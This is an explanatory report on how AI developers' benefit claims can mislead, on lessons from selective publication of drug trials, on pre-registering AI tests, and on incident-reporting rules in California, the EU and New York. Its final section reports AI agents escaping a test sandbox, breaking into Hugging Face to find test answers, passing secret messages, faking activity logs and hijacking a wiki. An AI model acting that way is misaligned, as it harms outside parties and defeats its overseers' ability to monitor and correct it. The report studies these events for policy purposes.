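That result comes from the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do for a programmer now. It is still good evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, because skilled people who had just done the work were wrong about whether the tool had helped or hindered them.

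METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower), and the new ones 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

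More developers than before refused to join METR's study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some participants never finished the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

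These losses probably made AI look less useful than it was, because the people and tasks it would have helped most were missing. METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. In May 2026 it published a survey instead of another trial, so the evidence again comes from self-reports.

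A company that surveys its own customers tends to overstate the benefit of its product, because people who found it useless have stopped using it. Suppose 100 people in an office try an AI assistant. Seventy give it up, and the other thirty each save five hours a week. A survey of current users would find an average saving of five hours, but the average for everyone who tried it is an hour and a half. If the thirty also overestimate how much time they save, as the developers in METR's study did, even an hour and a half is too high.

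### Compared with what

A benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and developers can usually measure only what happened. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments with the help of AI agents. The Rundown AI pointed out that the researchers also had more computing power, and that OpenAI had no controlled comparison. Some of the extra experiments might have happened without the agents. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures, because research has other bottlenecks.

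Comparisons over time are also harder to interpret when the work changes. In a second instalment in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October agents had completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method and had cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

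A change in the mix of tasks could produce a rise of that size by itself. An agent that succeeds at 80 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones would complete 24 of 100 tasks if researchers gave it 20 easy ones and 80 hard ones in March. If they had learned its limits by October and gave it 50 of each, it would complete 45 without having improved. Researchers may instead have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, in which case the published rise understates the improvement. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the task mix by running the old and new agents on the same set of tasks.

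Similar doubts apply to claims that an automated car crashes less often than human drivers, or that an AI system prescribes as safely as a doctor, because the drivers or patients being compared may face different conditions.

### Which outcome counts

The easiest things to count are often furthest from the result people want. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure measures how long the agents ran, in eight-hour units. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends a day making a discovery.

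In one case from software security, outsiders can follow the whole chain from activity to result. As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) tracks the results on a public dashboard, which gave the following figures for November 2. The last row comes from the dashboard's ledger, a list of individual findings.

| Stage | Number | Share of candidates |
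|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude produced | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

The number of candidates, shown in the top row of Anthropic's dashboard, is a poor measure of benefit because *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it. Each stage also isn't always a subset of the one before it, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review.

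The security company VulnCheck used the bottom row. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". He added that Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September, while the ledger showed only 15 more fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism, and Anthropic hadn't replied when the article appeared.

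In *Glasswing*, a German analysis, Cornelißen (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but chosen the least favourable one. The figure of 629 includes every reported flaw with a released patch, whether or not the maintainers answered the report. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products through the programme and quietly fixed. Cornelißen also mentions that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though he has an interest of his own because he runs a small AI scanning project.

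The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing 217 by all candidates gives 0.6 percent, while dividing 629 by the flaws reported to maintainers gives 12.4 percent. The second figure is the fairer measure of follow-through, because maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't heard about. It has also improved since May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

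Software becomes safer only when someone repairs it. Anthropic itself describes the number of patches as a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, and adds that a patch may not reach every user. Still, a low patch rate doesn't prove that the model's findings are bad, since many maintainers are volunteers with limited time and patches take a while to write. VulnCheck was right to ask about repairs, but its conclusion was too harsh.

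### Who does the rating

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It required judging in each case whether Claude had led the work or only helped, and a small bias in those judgments can have a large effect on the result.

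If Claude actually led 10 percent of the work, and the rater classified all of that correctly but also attributed to Claude 18 percent of the work that people had led, the published figure would be 26 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.18). The February figure makes so large an error less likely, because a rater that put Claude's share under 1 percent then can't have been wrongly attributing much work to it. The error would have had to grow over six months, which could happen if Anthropic changed the rater or if closer collaboration made it harder to tell who was leading. People who don't know the model's verdicts could settle most of this by checking a random sample of cases.

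Some evidence suggests that Claude rates its own findings generously. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude classed 91.5 percent of security flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers put 51.3 percent in those categories. The comparison is imperfect because maintainers don't rate every finding, and they may have reasons to play down flaws in their software.

Outside review helps, but readers need to know what the reviewers checked. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent because the security firms Anthropic engaged confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. They reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and there is no evidence that the rest would be confirmed at the same rate. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

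Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had a much worse experience. He found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and he had yet to assess the other nine. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because many of the reports that Anthropic sends to maintainers haven't been through the firms' review. They do show that a rate measured on checked findings can't be applied to unchecked ones.

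A developer can set its own goal and then decide whether it has met it. OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observed that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded them. The Rundown AI noticed that OpenAI's charts of agents' success left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Leaving out such cases can greatly change the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are unclear, the rate is 67 percent without the unclear cases and 40 percent with them.

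### Benefits that survive checking

Developers do publish figures that make their products look worse. In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25 percent of the time when they wrote the code that serves models to users. It could have published the first figure alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives only the higher figure in its title, but its text reports that the agents failed at three quarters of the coding tasks.

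It is hard to say whether that disclosure went against OpenAI's interests. Customers want capable agents, but a 25 percent success rate may reassure officials who worry about AI speeding up its own development. A company can have reasons to give a high estimate of how much AI speeds up research in one document and a low estimate in another.

Tests by outsiders are better evidence, and some show large gains. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic employees wrote the paper, but Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of the flaws as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws repaired in 2025.

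METR also runs its own tests of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Selective reporting by developers can't easily explain that finding, because the test results don't come from them. But a test of what models can do doesn't measure how many hours an employer's team will save. So readers have good reason to believe that models are improving quickly, but much less reason to trust any particular percentage of time or money saved.

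### Questions to ask about a benefit claim

- How many versions of the model did the developer test before it chose this one, and do customers get the same version?
- Which other tests did it run, and what were the results?
- Who used the product, and what happened to the people who refused, dropped out or gave it up? Did anyone time the work, or did users estimate the saving?
- What would have happened without the product? If the comparison is with an earlier date, did the tasks, the staff or the computing power change as well?
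- Does the number count activity, such as flaws found or hours run, or a result that someone outside the company would notice?
- What is the number a share of, and how many cases did the developer leave out because nobody had checked them or the outcome was unclear?
- Who judged success, who paid them, and has anyone independent judged a random sample again?
- Did the developer commit itself to publishing the figure before it knew what the figure would be?

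## What clinical trials show about selective publication

To measure selective reporting, researchers need the results that a company left out. Outsiders rarely have these for AI models, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has them for prescription drugs. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must submit its trial results to the agency and get approval.

### A complete file on 74 trials

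Before a drug trial starts, the FDA receives its protocol, which fixes how the company will collect and analyse the data. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results according to the protocol and submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse again. The FDA's file therefore includes trials regardless of how they turned out, and the company can't change what a trial was meant to measure.

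Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared this file with the medical journals. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed, eventually by certified letter.

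Each protocol named a primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the drug worked. The FDA called a trial positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on that measure. The trials it called "questionable" included some in which the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
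|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles reported 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) as positive, whereas only 51 percent of the trials in the FDA's file were positive.

Missing trials account for only about half of that gap. If the journals had reported the FDA's verdicts on the same 51 trials, 37 of them (73 percent) would have been positive. The other half comes from 11 articles that reported an unsuccessful trial as a success. Each highlighted a different, favourable result as if it were the primary outcome, and nine left out the real primary outcome. A public list of trials would have revealed the missing ones, but readers would have needed the protocols to notice the substituted outcomes.

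The drugs did work on average, but the journals also made them look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured the effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32 percent. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect size of 0.31 means the average patient on the drug does better than 62 percent of patients on the placebo, and 0.41 raises this to 66 percent. The inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent between drugs, which made it hard to tell which one worked best.

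Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. When an AI developer that publishes on its own website leaves out a result, there is less doubt about who withheld it, because no journal editor decides what appears there.

### What had improved by 2022

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated this comparison of FDA and journal data for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals had published all 15 accurately. Journals had openly reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and about a fifth higher, 0.29, in the journals, but this difference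 disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved.

All eight badly reported trials tested desvenlafaxine or vilazodone, the two drugs approved in 2008 and 2011. Six never appeared in a journal, including five of vilazodone. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in an article that combined them. Neither had succeeded on its own, and pooling the results that the FDA had accepted wouldn't have made them significant. But the article also used a different method for patients who dropped out, and the combined result became significant. An AI developer could do something similar by averaging several weak test results and changing how it treats unanswered questions.

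The sample is small and covers only the benefits of one class of drugs. New rules may partly explain the improvement, but antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and years of bad publicity over unpublished trials.

### Outcome switching

The 11 misleading articles in the 2008 study are examples of outcome switching, in which researchers plan to measure one outcome and then report another. A trial usually measures many outcomes, so researchers who switch can benefit from luck, as a company can when it picks the best of 27 Chatbot Arena scores. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 30 percent chance of appearing beneficial on at least one of 14 independent outcomes.

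*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if there was no public protocol, with the trial's registry entry. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

The articles left out 19 of the 97 primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction.

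All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent them 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors didn't seem to know that the guidelines allow researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change.

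COMPare counted discrepancies without judging motives, and many may have been harmless. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review with some evidence on motive. In the eight studies that had looked into it, switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials. COMPare's practical lesson is that a public plan doesn't correct anything unless someone compares it with the published results and someone with authority acts on the differences.

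### Registration and enforcement

The main remedy was to make trial plans public before the results were known. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, where researchers enter a trial's purpose, design and planned outcomes. Few researchers registered their trials until 2004, when leading journal editors announced they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations then rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005.

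The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration mandatory for many trials and required sponsors to post basic results, whether or not a journal published them. But enforcement was lax. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than $5 billion in fines remained uncollected, which they attributed to a lack of political will. They also cited research on depression trials showing that proper registration and reporting were still rare years after becoming mandatory, and that journals kept publishing trials registered late or not at all.

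Turner and colleagues prefer a format called Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to accept a study before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals had offered it by late 2021, though few major medical journals had.

### The fall in successful heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

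One likely reason is that registration stopped researchers from picking their best result afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have presented those findings as their main results, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56 percent), depending on whether the 12 include the two that found a benefit on their primary outcome. That is close to the earlier rate.

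This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. The trials were all registered after 2000 and never before, so anything else that changed around that time could also be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For instance, the share of trials comparing a treatment with a placebo barely changed.

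The outcomes that the trials measured also changed. Judging by the paper's list of trials, about half of the earlier ones relied on measurements such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, while only four of the later ones did. This can't explain the whole fall in the success rate, because among the trials that counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks, successes still dropped from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

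Very large trials often fail to find a benefit in any case. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28 percent) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found, but nobody can say how much. If AI developers began to register their tests, officials should likewise expect fewer impressive results, even if the models were as good as before.

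### What the equivalents would be for AI

The closest equivalent to a drug trial is a test of the final AI model with fixed tasks and settings. Developers also test a model constantly while they train it, and registering every one of those runs would make the important ones hard to find. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for AI evaluations that includes pre-registration, which means recording the tests and the outcomes that will count before anyone knows the results. It suggests that an organisation could specify in advance which tests will track progress during development and which it will use on the final model. A regulator could then refuse to consider any result from a test that the developer hadn't registered before running it.

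A benchmark's name isn't specific enough to serve as a registered primary outcome. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for organising published test results. It traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" through five levels, down to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that benchmark. A developer that registered only "MATH" could choose the version, the questions and the scoring rule later. The test settings matter too, and 96.5 percent of the model and measure combinations in the paper's data lacked at least one detail needed to rerun the test.

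The plan should also state what would count as failure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to describe the results that would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

A developer that wants to show its chatbot gives safe advice about medicines could register the exact model version and 500 questions written by outside pharmacists. The primary outcome would be the share of answers that two pharmacists consider dangerous without knowing which system wrote them. The developer would commit to running the test once, counting any share above 1 percent as a failure, and publishing the result by a certain date.

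Tests of dangerous abilities need an additional safeguard because a low score may suit the developer. A drug company has no reason to test its drug half-heartedly, but an AI developer can get a reassuring score by prompting its model badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to work at bringing out what a model can do. It allows them to adjust prompts and scoring between runs if they document each change, its reason and its effect. The registered plan for such a test should therefore specify how hard the testers will try to bring out the model's abilities.

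A complete file of results, like the FDA's archive, is the hardest part to copy for AI. Evaluation Cards covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models, but these are published results, so it resembles the medical journals more than the FDA's archive. Adding more published results wouldn't show how many unfavourable tests developers withheld. The FDA can demand a full account because it can refuse approval, and a regulator without that power would need another way to compel one.

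A government laboratory that ran its own tests would at least have a complete record of them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology planned to start testing models in summer 2026 on data that developers can't use for training. But developers decide whether to submit a model, and the programme doesn't give the institute a record of developers' own tests.

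### Where the comparison weakens

A developer can rerun many AI tests overnight until it likes the result, which a company can't do secretly with a large drug trial. If a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, the best of 1,000 runs will score about 80 percent. The developer could then register a plan, wait a week and present that old run as new. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration". They argue that outside review of the plan discourages it, because even a small change that a reviewer insists on can make the old results useless.

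Rerunning a test honestly would remove the luck, but not the advantage of having chosen a test that favors the model. A developer could try 50 benchmarks in private, register the five on which its model does best, and then get the same good scores again. To prevent this, either someone else has to choose the questions or the plan has to predate the model.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried the second approach. After a pilot with 14 existing models, it registered its datasets, 11 configurations and rules for excluding data on March 25, 2026. It then applied the plan to six models released later, so it couldn't have tried the plan on them first. This approach suits outside testers better than developers. Developers have their own models before anyone else does, so they would have to register their plans before they finished training.

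Models also change much faster than drugs. A pill contains the same molecule for decades, but a developer may update a chatbot every week, so a test result can be out of date by the time people read it. Testers could address much of this problem by registering one plan and applying it to every new release.

Test questions that become public can end up in the training data of later models, so testers have a good reason to keep part of a plan secret. Repositories in other fields already let researchers file a dated plan and keep it hidden until they choose to release it. But a developer could file twenty hidden plans and reveal only the one that produced favorable results. To prevent this, a repository for AI tests would need to publish how many plans each developer had filed and what became of them.

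Cheap tests also help regulators, because outsiders can repeat them without recruiting hundreds of patients, though so far they seldom do. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. Differences in test settings could explain many of these discrepancies without any selective reporting.

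### Attempts to pre-register AI tests

Researchers have experimented with pre-registration in AI for several years, mostly on a small scale. For *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine-learning researchers tried a short template on a sample prediction task. Several of them might have overestimated their model's accuracy without it. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the proposal, explains that choosing the type of model in advance can be too restrictive. The template therefore has two parts, and researchers fill in the first before they train anything.

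Later projects have had to allow for frequent changes. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), on a system that generates personalised content, fixed its test data and scoring rules in advance, limited how often the system could be modified and recorded failed attempts. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a pre-registered audit of model rankings, logged 147 amendments to its plan, disclosed the ones that affected its hypotheses and kept every negative result. This openness is commendable, but few officials would have time to read 147 amendments.

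Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses pre-registration and has found that it speeds up evaluations without lowering their quality. Their own protocol has been tested less. Five of their six illustrative cases reconstruct studies that others had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical. They answer the common complaint that pre-registration prevents exploration by noting that researchers may depart from a plan if they explain why. But they concede that the protocol doesn't suit very short timelines, and a developer hurrying to release a model may have only days for its final tests.

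Pre-registration seems to be uncommon in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it and proposes that they should. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Evaluation Cards draws mostly on existing databases and may have no source for such links.

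Even with widespread registration, regulators wouldn't know how selectively developers had published their results up to now. To find out, someone would have to do a study like the one Turner and colleagues did on antidepressants. The researchers would take a developer's full internal list of tests for a few past models and count how many of the good and bad results the developer published.

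## Which AI failures count as reportable incidents

Developers can register a planned test in advance but not an accident, so lawmakers define in advance which accidents a company must report. An event outside that definition never enters the official count, even if hundreds of people at the company know about it. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and a California official said the event fell below the reporting threshold in the state's new AI safety law.

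### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a popular website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose AI was responsible.

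On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had escaped the isolated environment where they were taking an internal test of hacking skill with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They had gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gives a longer chronology. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face around July 10. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI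 concedes that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI's agents escaped human control and attacked an outside company, an event OpenAI called a "warning shot". Neither company reported any physical injury, and the known damage was modest. Lawmakers tend to define incidents by the damage they cause, so this event is a good test of their definitions.

### California's SB 53

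SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The July breach injured nobody, so it doesn't qualify.
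2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The agents' conduct fits this clause well, because the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. Nothing reported about Hugging Face comes close.
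3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again without an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This clause doesn't require an injury. The deception must, however, demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

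The deception clause is the only one the breach could plausibly have met. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, said the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

The evaluation exclusion in California's AI law appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations meant to bring out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to bring out hacking skill, so a lawyer could argue that deceiving OpenAI was no part of it. Some of the unauthorised messaging also began during training, which isn't an evaluation. It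 is harder to tell whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law provides no way to measure that.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That reading is reasonable for the clauses that require injury or catastrophic harm. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, neither official explains how the office interpreted the deception clause.

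A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, because it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20. It had already told the public by then. But if the events that its team noticed in late May had counted, a report would have been due by the middle of June, almost four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A report then could have been much more useful, because there was still time to prevent the attack.

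A report might not have reached the public anyway, because the codified section, available from Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents.

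The first summary of incidents reported under SB 53 could show none for 2026, unless companies have confidentially reported others. Yet that year Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those cases. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the threshold is so high, a company can go years without filing a report whether or not it obeys the law.

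### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
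- serious harm to property or the environment

In Europe, serious harm to one person is enough to make an AI failure a serious incident, whether or not the developer lost control of the system. If a chatbot's bad advice led to an overdose, that could count as a serious incident there, but it wouldn't normally be a critical safety incident in California.

It isn't clear that the Hugging Face breach fits this definition. Nobody died, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so any disruption was reversible. It is debatable whether stolen data and credentials amount to serious harm to property. The breach might have infringed data protection duties if the agents accessed personal data, but on July 16 Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached any customer or partner data.

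The definition also has no effect unless someone has a duty to report, and the Act creates two such duties. One is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as those used in hiring or education, to report serious incidents to national authorities. In September 2025 the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance for applying the article. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction under the draft can include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The list is broad, but a company has to report such a fault only if it leads to one of the harms in the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's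 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the final guidance was still missing in the summer of 2026.

The EU has also postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. It published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, on July 24, three days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts or toys. The revised *Article 113* postpones the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems, but not the duty to report incidents. Since August 2026, companies have therefore formally had to report serious incidents, but only those involving high-risk systems, whose rules don't yet apply. They will probably file few reports before December 2027.

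The Act's other reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The duty has applied since August 2025. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later, so it couldn't have fined OpenAI at the time of the breach.

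Anselm Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside this duty too. He points out that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that Article 55 covers models already on it. The model mainly responsible for the breach was unreleased, and the test was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests take place before release.

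His argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI described only the other model, a research model, as "pre-release". OpenAI says the research model drove the main intrusion, but that Sol's agents also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for pre-market testing is hard to apply to its part in the breach.

OpenAI did send the EU an incident report about a different case. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. A Commission spokesman later said a report had arrived, but did not say when OpenAI had sent it or under which rule.

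The filing is odd because the agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has shown that they did any measurable harm. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Signatories have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An event without harm has no obvious deadline. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said that the industry lacks an established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour and promised to publish a disclosure framework.

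The Digital Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will receive serious incident reports about AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that the new text clarifies the office's inspection powers. Those powers could let officials see records that a company left out of its report, although they would first need a reason to look.

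### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't apply to the breach. Even if it had applied, it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because it has the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law and the same exclusion for evaluations.

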